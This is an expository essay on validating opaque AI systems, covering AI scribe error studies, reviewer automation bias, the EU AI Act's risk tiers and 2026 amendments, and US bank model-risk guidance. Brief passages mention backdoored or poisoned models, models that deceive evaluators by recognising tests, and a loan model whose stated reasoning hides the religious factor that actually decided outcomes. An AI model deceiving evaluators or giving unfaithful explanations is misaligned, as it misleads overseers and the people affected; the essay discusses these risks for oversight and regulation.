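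NHS England's distinction is more useful for safety because it depends on how easily a user can verify the output. A doctor can compare a transcript with a recording line by line, but has to remember the whole conversation to notice what a summary left out.

However, the stricter label may bring less checking than it seems to. NHS England's supplier registry requires at least Class I registration with the MHRA. Class I is the lowest of the UK's four main classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). Its manufacturers generally declare their own compliance, while higher classes need an outside body's assessment. Suppliers also certify their own registry entries, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks for completeness. It does tell hospitals to prepare a safety case and to monitor the tool with data collected independently of the manufacturer. An AI scribe could still reach a hospital in either country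 without an outside body having tested its notes.

Both systems also treat a tool's stated purpose as a limit on what it does. The cardiologists using the Dutch scribe once found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had described a history of cancer. The documentation tool had produced what looked like treatment advice, in a field outside its users' specialty. NHS England warns that generative models can do this unprompted, and that users can unintentionally steer a tool beyond its intended purpose. It recommends restrictive output formats, a sensible precaution, but the format of a free-text note can't be very restrictive.

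### How often drafts are wrong

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Davis, describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of the scribe's drafts of their own notes, usually on the day of the visit. They recorded four kinds of error and scored each from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The table counts scores of 4 and 5 as serious.

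| Kind of error | Drafts affected | Rated serious |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted information | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented information | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Possible bias against a group of patients | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The 23 serious errors fell in 19 drafts, or 5.3% of those rated. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. One serious error was a false statement that a patient had diabetes, and another was the omission of a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Inventions were less common than omissions but twice as likely to be serious (22% versus 11%).

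These are good data on what doctors notice in ordinary practice, but the physicians were volunteers and most rated fewer drafts than the researchers requested. The pilot ran in July and August 2024, so its error rates may not apply to current tools.

Other studies report much lower figures, partly because they count differently. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe that used video as well as sound on simulated medication histories. Compared with a human-written reference, 46 of 2,160 data points were wrong, or about 2%. But a note contains many data points. If errors were independent and a note had 20 of them, the chance of at least one error would be

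1 − (1 − 46/2,160)^20 ≈ 35%

That is close to the 32% of drafts with some quality concern at Davis. The match is partly luck, because the two studies tested different tools on different tasks, but it shows that a 2% error rate and a 32% error rate can describe similar performance. A hospital comparing products should ask whether each error rate is a share of facts, sentences or whole notes.

### Why validation is difficult

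The simulated study could compare notes with a reference, but ordinary consultations rarely have one. The doctor's own note is an imperfect substitute because doctors leave things out too. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026) says that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation. A scribe that omits something from 18% of notes might therefore be an improvement. To find out, researchers would need to record consultations, have some doctors write notes without AI, and check both sets of notes against the recordings.

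Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as an error and how much it matters. In the simulated study, the scribe recorded no known allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns. The researchers counted this as incorrect content, not as an omission, but the next doctor would miss the allergy either way. At Davis, only the treating physician rated each draft, so the study could not measure agreement between reviewers. *Beyond human ears* (2025), a commentary on AI scribes, notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others also include clinical inconsistencies and omissions.

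When two independent reviewers find different errors, the overlap between their lists can help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 20 serious errors in a set of notes, the other finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors on the first reviewer's list. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors, a rough estimate of the total is 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30. Together they found 25, which suggests that both missed five. This works only if the reviewers miss errors independently and agree on which of their findings are real errors. Both may overlook the same subtle omission, so the estimate is probably too low.

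Omissions are hard to see because nothing in the draft points to them. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six products for primary care and found omissions or deleted words in all six, including the three whose medical notes it rated excellent. A tool can help a doctor catch invented details by linking each sentence of the note to the part of the transcript it came from, but this does not reveal a missing allergy, because there is no sentence to link. To help catch omissions, the tool would have to highlight the parts of the transcript it had not used, much of which would be small talk.

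Hospitals know little about the models they test. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) explains that independent validation is difficult because developers keep their models proprietary, so its researchers relied on clinicians' audits of randomly selected notes. Those audits become less useful if the provider updates the model without notice.

### How many errors review catches

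The physicians at Davis changed a median of 9% of the words in the drafts and left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. Many drafts may have needed little editing, since the physicians had no quality concerns about 68% of those they rated. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, which probably reflects differences in style as well as care. The study did not measure how many errors remained in the signed notes.

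Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated a related task in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*. They asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average and sent more than a third of the flawed drafts unedited.

For a given kind of error,

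rate in signed notes = rate in drafts × (1 − share caught)

If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch a third of those errors, about 3.5% of signed notes would contain one. If doctors caught nine in ten, the figure would be about 0.5%. Doctors may well do better with notes than with messages, because they were in the room and remember the conversation. But the 5.3% depends on what doctors noticed when rating their drafts. If the physicians at Davis missed a third of the serious errors, the true rate in drafts was about 8%.

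Expertise reduces but does not eliminate what the FDA calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the rating was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from about 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from about 80% to 20%.

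Doctors could become less careful as they get used to reviewing drafts. If 19 drafts in 20 have no serious error, a doctor who skims will rarely miss one, and a better tool gives even less reason to read closely. Review also has to take less time than writing the note, or the scribe saves no time. There is little direct evidence on how vigilance changes over months of using an AI scribe, and the Davis pilot was too short to provide much.

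Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring how much doctors edit the AI's drafts. This requires few resources, but a fall in editing could mean either that the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them. To find out which, a hospital could plant errors in drafts of simulated consultations, have doctors review them every few months, and count how many errors they catch. It should not plant errors in real notes, since a missed one could injure a patient.

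Human review is therefore a useful safeguard, but having a reviewer is weak evidence of safety. Rules that require a professional to review and finalise a draft would be stronger if they also required evidence that reviewers catch important errors.

### Rating influence and consequence

The FDA has proposed a way to match evidence to risk for AI in another area, drug regulation. Under its January 2025 draft guidance, a developer defines the question that a model will help answer and the model's role in answering it. The developer then rates the risk based on the model's influence (how much its output counts relative to other evidence) and the decision's consequence (how bad the result of a wrong decision could be). In one of the FDA's examples, a model's output alone determines which participants in a drug trial need monitoring in hospital for a life-threatening side effect. Influence and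 consequence are both high, so the developer needs strong evidence that the model is credible.

The draft covers AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs, so it does not apply to AI scribes. But it illustrates why a single rating for a note-writing tool would be misleading. When the doctor signs the AI-written note about the patient with the penicillin rash, the note has moderate influence, because the doctor also remembers the visit. If the patient arrives unconscious that night with a severe infection, an emergency doctor may have only the words "no known allergies". The same sentence then has high influence, and the consequence of an error is also high.

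A hospital could test the tool much more thoroughly on allergies than on small talk. It could also rely on the tool less, for example by having a nurse ask about allergies separately and store that list where the tool can't access it. The second approach is probably cheaper, and it works even if nobody knows why the model omits information.

In August 2026, the FDA published a similar proposal for generative AI in medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a grid with two axes: the consequence of relying on a wrong output, and the activity the software performs, from giving information to acting autonomously. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, reports that the evidence expected would depend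 on a function's position on the grid. The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product, not just the underlying model.

Activity is a worse measure for clinical notes than influence. "No known allergies" does not direct anyone to act, so it would score low for activity even when a doctor relies on it completely. The consequence score could partly compensate, but only if the assessor considers later readers of the note. The proposal is not yet policy and does not settle which functions count as devices. RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments on the proposal.

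### Accuracy or explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that in medicine, it matters more whether a system is reliably accurate for a particular task than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. London concluded that a plausible explanation is a poor substitute for careful testing, because doctors have also adopted treatments based on convincing theories, only for trials to show that they did not help.

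*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reaches a compatible conclusion. It criticizes methods that explain a model's individual decisions after the fact. A heat map, for instance, may show which part of an X-ray influenced a diagnosis, but not what the model found there or whether the model was right to rely on it. Doctors may fill the gap with their own reasoning and trust the result too much. The paper recommends thorough validation instead, but accepts that explanations can help developers look for faults.

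The opposing view is that nobody can properly correct a fault without knowing its cause. Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe its best example, a pneumonia risk model that had learned that asthma lowered a patient's chance of dying. Patients with asthma had in fact died less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to send home could have killed people, even though the model's predictions matched past records. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model's rules.

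London could reply that nobody had validated the model for the right task, because predicting who died under existing care is different from predicting who would be safe at home. This is correct, but the researchers learned from the readable rules that they had the wrong test. Explanations can therefore help find faults even if they are poor evidence that a system is safe.

London's standard is the right one for AI scribes, but providers have rarely met it. Scribes are harder to validate than aspirin, which had outcomes researchers could count and a chemical composition that stayed the same. A scribe's note seldom has a reference to compare it with, and the model behind it can change. Explaining the model's computation would not fill this gap, because a doctor who wants to know whether a patient is allergic to penicillin still has to check the recording or ask the patient.

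Repair requires some knowledge of what caused an error, but often not an understanding of the model's individual weights. A doctor can delete an invented diagnosis without knowing where it came from. To stop it recurring, the tool's provider first needs to know which step failed. If the recording contains "nebivolol" and the transcript does not, transcription failed, and adding drug names to the speech model's vocabulary may fix it. If the transcript is right and the note is wrong, the provider can change the drafting instructions or the model. Either way, it can test the repair on new consultations.

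This kind of diagnosis depends on keeping the recording and the transcript. Deleting them quickly protects patients' privacy but removes the best evidence of what went wrong. Privacy limits similarly slowed Anthropic's search for the faults in Claude. NHS England tells hospitals to ask how long a product keeps each type of data. A reasonable compromise would be to keep recordings from a small sample of consenting patients for a few months, and use them to check notes and trace faults.

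## The EU AI Act: tiers set by a list of uses

What the EU AI Act requires of a tool depends mostly on the tool's stated purpose, which also largely decides how health regulators treat an AI scribe. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four risk tiers.

1. *Prohibited.* The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
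2. *High risk.* This tier covers uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications. Providers have to meet detailed requirements before the system goes into use.
3. *Transparency.* People must know when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers must mark generated text, images and audio so that software can recognise them.
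4. *Minimal risk.* Everything else carries almost no duties under the Act, apart from a general one to help staff understand AI.

The tiers can overlap, since a high-risk system that interacts with people is also subject to transparency duties. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

The Commission, the EU's executive, gives opacity as a reason for the law. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly. But opacity doesn't affect a system's tier. A decision tree that is easy to read is high-risk if it decides who gets a personal loan, just as an opaque language model would be.

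### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Under the first route in the European Commission's online text of *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product safety laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. Software that helps steer a surgical robot is a typical example.

The second route is Annex III, a list that covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses named within each area count. Under essential services, for example, the list includes assessing an individual's creditworthiness, but excludes detecting financial fraud and does not mention lending to companies. If a lender used one model for both mortgages and company loans, only the mortgage use would fall in the high-risk tier,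 even if the model skewed both kinds of decision in the same way.

A firm can check a list to see which tier its use falls in, whereas United States bank supervisors leave much more to judgement. But harmful uses that nobody anticipated stay off the list until somebody adds them. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas without a new law, but it cannot add a ninth area.

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Because sales materials count, a provider can't advertise a tool for hiring while disclaiming that use in the small print. The definition also gives the provider considerable control over its system's tier.

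The tier of the hospital's summariser could depend on the purpose for which it is sold. European device rules generally require an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a summariser sold for that purpose would be high-risk by the first route. One sold purely for documentation may not be a medical device at all, and Annex III lists emergency triage but not note-writing. A summariser that can omit a penicillin allergy could therefore fall in the same tier as a tool that drafts e-mails.

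### An exemption for minor tasks

Some systems on the Annex III list escape the high-risk tier under Article 6(3), if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing a decision. At least one of four conditions must also hold. The system

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents;
- improves the result of work a person has already done;
- detects departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
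- does preparatory work for an assessment.

None of this applies to a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their finances or reliability. A model that rates loan applicants does this, so it is high-risk even if an underwriter makes the final decision.

A model that only summarises each application for the underwriter is harder to classify. A summary that leaves out a pay rise can decide the outcome, and the underwriter may never notice, yet a plain summary arguably evaluates nobody and looks like preparatory work. The provider could measure whether a summary "materially influences" decisions by giving underwriters the same applications with and without it and comparing their decisions. Article 6 does not require that experiment, but the provider has to document its reasoning,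 register the system in an EU database and show the documentation to authorities on request.

Firms often struggle with these questions. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 business AI systems under a draft of the Act. It judged that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not decide about the other 40%. That is a large share for a scheme whose main attraction is that people can look up a system's tier. The share today could be quite different, because the sample was not random and the draft did not yet include the exemption.

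Official guidance on classification was due by 2 February 2026. The European Commission published a draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, in May and took comments until 23 July. The draft's examples show how fine the distinctions are. A public health AI system that invites people to breast screening is high-risk if it also evaluates whether they are eligible. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the entry covering such evaluations, provided that nobody uses its output to set priorities.

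### Which duties an opaque model can meet

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems.

| Article | What it requires | Evidence available for an opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | A list of risks, with tests and pass marks set in advance |
| 10 | Relevant, representative data, checked for bias | The provider's own test data, but seldom the original training text |
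| 11 | Technical documentation before release | The provider's own design records, plus whatever its supplier discloses |
| 12 | Automatic logs | Inputs, outputs and model versions |
| 13 | Enough information for deployers to interpret and use the output | Error rates, known faults and limits of use |
| 14 | Effective human oversight | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test results, simulated attacks and scans for backdoors |

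A provider can meet most of these requirements with an opaque model because they concern the work around the model. *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes risk management as a continuous process that the provider plans, runs and regularly reviews. The provider can do this without knowing how the model computes its outputs. Logs are also straightforward to keep, and they are valuable for diagnosis because the provider can use them to see whether a fault began when the model's version changed.

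Data is more difficult if the lender builds its loan system on a model that another company trained. The lender can check its own test applications, but it has probably never seen the model's training text. It is unclear how much Article 10 requires of a firm that adapts another company's model. Hardly any firm could build a high-risk system on a commercial language model if it had to vouch for the whole training set. But if it only had to vouch for the data it added, nobody would be responsible for most of the model's training data, at least for that use.

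The Act is more helpful on testing for bias. To measure religious bias, the lender may need to know applicants' religions, which European data protection law normally makes difficult. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process such data for this purpose, but only when strictly necessary, under strict safeguards, and if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. The lender should therefore start with pairs of invented applications, which isolate the effect of religion better than real ones do.

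An opaque model may be able to comply with Article 13, which requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The details in the European Commission's text of *Article 13* are mostly about performance: the level of accuracy, the circumstances that affect it and the foreseeable risks. Providers have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques as a way to comply. These can help, but a deployer who receives fluent, misleading explanations may use the output less appropriately than one who receives only an accurate table of error rates.

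Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. The Act sets no minimum share of errors for them to catch. A provider could therefore supply a well-designed override button and good training materials without finding out whether reviewers use either. Testing whether reviewers catch errors planted in simulated cases would give much better evidence that oversight works, and the test works equally well for readable and unreadable models.

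The provision closest to the problem of backdoors is Article 15, which in the European Commission's text (*Article 15*) calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. The lender can buy from a supplier it trusts, scan the weights if it has them, and check the output by independent means. It cannot show that no trigger exists, and the article sensibly does not require this, since nobody could comply. But words such as "appropriate" leave open how much scanning is enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) found legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the provisions into items such as documented error rates and completed robustness tests,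 which a provider can tick off whether its tests are good or poor.

Articles 9 to 15 do not clearly require anyone to understand a model's internal computation. I would defend that choice for note-writing, where no readable system does the job, drawing on London's argument about aspirin. The defence is weaker for credit, because lenders have used readable scorecards for decades and a rule favouring them would not stop anyone from lending.

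### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system from the Annex III list, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

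The lender could easily write a letter that looks like such an explanation, stating that the model recommended rejection, an underwriter agreed, and the main element was the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. But the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues showed that a model can cite that ratio when something else, such as the applicant's religion, made the difference. The letter would then mislead the applicant even though it accurately reported the model's written reasoning.

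The lender could give a better explanation by rerunning the application many times with a lower debt, a longer employment history or no mention of religion, and telling the applicant which changes altered the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a data protection case about automated credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice held that giving people a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, but that it could be enough to tell them how different personal data would have led to a different result. A lender using an opaque model can meet that standard reasonably well, although reruns reveal only the effects of changes that somebody thought to test.

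*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The applicant's letter should be judged by that test. An article from the research programme AlgoSoc expresses more doubt about the practical effect of the right in Article 86, because that right overlaps with the older one in data protection law and covers only high-risk systems.

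Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rule that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An applicant who relies on Article 86 before then could face an argument about whether any system yet counts as high-risk. The right under data protection law does not have this problem.

### Who checks

For most Annex III uses, including credit, the provider assesses its own system. Under the procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and later monitoring match that documentation. It then declares that the system complies.

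Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception on the list. Under Article 43, their providers need an outside assessment if no harmonised standard exists or if they have not fully applied one. The lender, by contrast, assesses itself even without a standard, using only the text of the law. Regulated products follow the procedure in their own product law, which often involves an outside assessor.

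Self-assessment is cheap and fast, and Europe does not have enough qualified assessors to examine every hiring tool. Self-assessment is least reliable for opaque models, because the results depend heavily on which tests the provider chooses. A lender that never runs paired applications will not document a skew by religion, and its file will show fewer problems than that of a more careful competitor. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the rest of the list after considering how well self-assessment is working and whether enough assessors are available.

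Authorities can also investigate later, and can demand a provider's documentation and data sets and, in some cases, its source code. The national financial supervisor normally does this for a bank's loan system. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. It can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them. An authority needs a reason to investigate first, but these powers could then amount to white-box access, which is more than most buyers get.

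### A separate track for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so a list of uses cannot determine its tier. The Act instead gives its provider duties that apply however customers use the model. The provider must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-weight models can be exempt from the first two duties if their licences and disclosures are open enough.

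Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most advanced capabilities that could spread widely through society. The Act presumes that a model belongs here if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

because each token takes about two operations per weight to process and four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 100 billion weights crosses the line at about 17 trillion tokens. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments, with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens, used about 2 × 10^22 operations, or a five-hundredth of the threshold.

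Training compute appeals to regulators because it is easy to count and hard to dispute, but it is only a proxy for capability. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then in two years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with a quarter of the compute, well below the threshold. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its capabilities and number of users, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The number of users does not matter in this way under Annex III.

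Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its safety chapter focuses on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under it, developers should also reduce the chance that a model deceives its evaluators, but it is hard to show that they have done so because models increasingly recognise tests.

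Following the Code is useful evidence of compliance but does not legally establish it. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

This track helps the lender less than it might expect. Unfair lending is not one of the four dangers, so a provider could follow the entire Code without ever testing the model on a loan application.

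### When a deployer becomes the provider

The example company's model can fall under the Act in several ways at once.

| Use | Tier | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting e-mails | Transparency or minimal risk | The seller |
| Summarising patient notes | High risk if the tool is a medical device that needs outside assessment | The seller, unless the hospital gives it a new purpose |
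| Deciding personal loans | High risk | The seller of a purpose-built loan system, or the lender if it builds or repurposes one |

If the lender buys a finished loan system and uses it as intended, the lender is only a deployer. It has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months and assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. A provider has many more duties, including all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

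Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the lender buys a general office assistant for e-mail, and an underwriter starts pasting in loan applications and asking it which to refuse. If that becomes normal practice, the lender has probably become the provider of a high-risk system.

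The lender then needs information that only the original provider has. The 2026 amendment strengthened the lender's position by specifying that the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation. A provider that refuses can be fined. This addresses opacity caused by withheld access, and it could be one of the most useful changes for anyone validating a model.

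But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A cautious company could put that restriction in all its standard terms. The exemption is fair to a firm that never wanted its e-mail assistant to be used to assess credit. It also means that the deployers who stray furthest from a tool's purpose, and so most need to know its faults, may have no right to learn them. The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to have a written agreement on information and access, but this helps the lender only if the supplier is willing to agree to those terms.

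Silent updates raise another difficulty because they may substantially modify the lender's system although nobody at the lender touched it. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre on regulation, stresses that AI systems change frequently, and reported in June that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until the rules are clear, the lender would do well to insist on a fixed version and retest before accepting a new one.

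### Missing standards and later dates

The duties for high-risk systems rely on technical standards to turn words such as "appropriate" into methods and measurements. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a new one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management. The rest were still in development. The lender can therefore look up how to organise its compliance work, but not how to measure whether its model is accurate enough. National guides fill some of the gap. The *Conformity assessment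 guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, offers practical recommendations while the standards are pending, but has no legal force.

The delay was the EU's main reason for amending the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation also cites delays in setting up national authorities. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, signed it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. Duties for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

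The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and guidance. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, as CERRE explains. Fixed dates let firms plan and prevent a slow standards committee from postponing the law indefinitely. But the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing.

Some of the other changes directly affect the tiers. The regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to the regulation, providers could not determine from the old definition whether their systems qualified. AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery moved largely to its own product law. The ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect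 on 2 December 2026.

The amendments left much of the Act unchanged. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, the existing prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose models continued to apply, and most transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026. Output from generative systems already on the market did not have to be marked until 2 December. The Annex III list, the exemption for minor tasks and the substance of Articles 9 to 15 also stayed largely the same.

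### Too demanding, or too slow

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) sees that continuity as the problem. Raposo argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", and thinks the EU has mostly given itself more time.

This is largely right about the high-risk duties, which will be almost as demanding in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026. But it understates the importance of the new rules on technical access, which could change what a lender can find out about a model. How demanding the duties are also depends heavily on the missing standards. "Appropriate" accuracy could mean a costly testing programme or a short report, so it is hard to know yet whether the Act requires too much.

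The opposite objection is that people will go without the Act's protection for longer. A skew of 3.7 percentage points changes about 37 decisions for every thousand applicants in the affected group, and a lender can make many decisions in 16 months. BEUC's point that people cannot contest decisions they do not understand also applies before December 2027. Laws on discrimination and data protection give these applicants some protection in the meantime, but those laws mostly help people who already suspect that something went wrong. Articles 9 to 15 would make providers look for faults before anyone complains.

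The institutions say the postponement prevents legal uncertainty and keeps the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The institutions have a good case for some delay. Without standards or functioning authorities, many firms would have spent money on paperwork that nobody could properly assess, and careful firms would have spent the most.

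The treatment of older systems is much harder to defend. High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, so a provider can keep selling an unchanged system after the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but the exemption for private systems has no end date. A lender that puts its loan system into service in November 2027 could run it for years without meeting Articles 9 to 15. It would lose the exemption if it made a repair large enough to count as a significant change, which gives it a reason to leave a faulty model alone. Extending the 2030 deadline to private systems would remove that reason.

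## United States banks: tiers set by judgement

Banks in the United States have to judge for themselves how much checking each model needs, whereas the EU lists high-risk uses, including personal credit. Government examiners then review the banks' judgement. For fifteen years, US banks and examiners worked from guidance that suited statistical models such as credit scores. Three federal agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026, but the replacement excludes generative AI.

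The three agencies are the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks.

### Validating a credit score under the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it. The OCC (2011) listed three parts of a sound validation: evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened.

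Suppose that the lender is an American bank with a conventional credit-scoring model. The model estimates *p*, the chance that an applicant will default, from two facts:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −4 + 0.05 × (debt payments as a percentage of income) + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past two years)

The numbers are invented, but real scorecards often have this form. An applicant who spends 30% of income on debt payments and has missed none scores −2.5, which means a default risk of about 7.6%. One missed payment raises the risk to about 15.4%.

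*Conceptual soundness.* The 2011 guidance called for banks to document a model's design, theory and logic, and generally to support them with published research and sound industry practice. A validator can ask why one missed payment counts as much as 16 percentage points of debt, or whether the bank built the model on data from people like its current applicants. If the 0.8 had a minus sign, the validator would see the mistake before any loans went bad.

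*Ongoing monitoring.* The bank checks whether the model still suits its applicants. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band when the bank built the model with the share now:

index = sum over bands of (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

If half of applicants used to fall in the riskier of two bands and 70% do now, the index is about 0.17. A common rule of thumb is to investigate anything above 0.1 and to treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

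*Outcomes analysis.* If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default, the bank should expect about 50 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 7 if defaults are independent. Eighty defaults would be strong evidence that something was wrong, though not necessarily with the model's design, because a recession can push many borrowers into default together.

The guidance also called for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who have the incentive and skill to criticise a model and the influence to get it changed. Model users often make poor challengers because they are less likely to question results that favour them. For example, a loan officer whose bonus depends on lending volume will seldom complain that the model approves too many people.

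### The same checks on a language model

Suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a language model that processes each application and outputs "approve" or "reject". It is debatable whether this is a model under the 2011 definition, which required a quantitative output. The Federal Reserve and OCC said that more qualitative approaches outside the definition should go through a rigorous control process, but did not describe that process.

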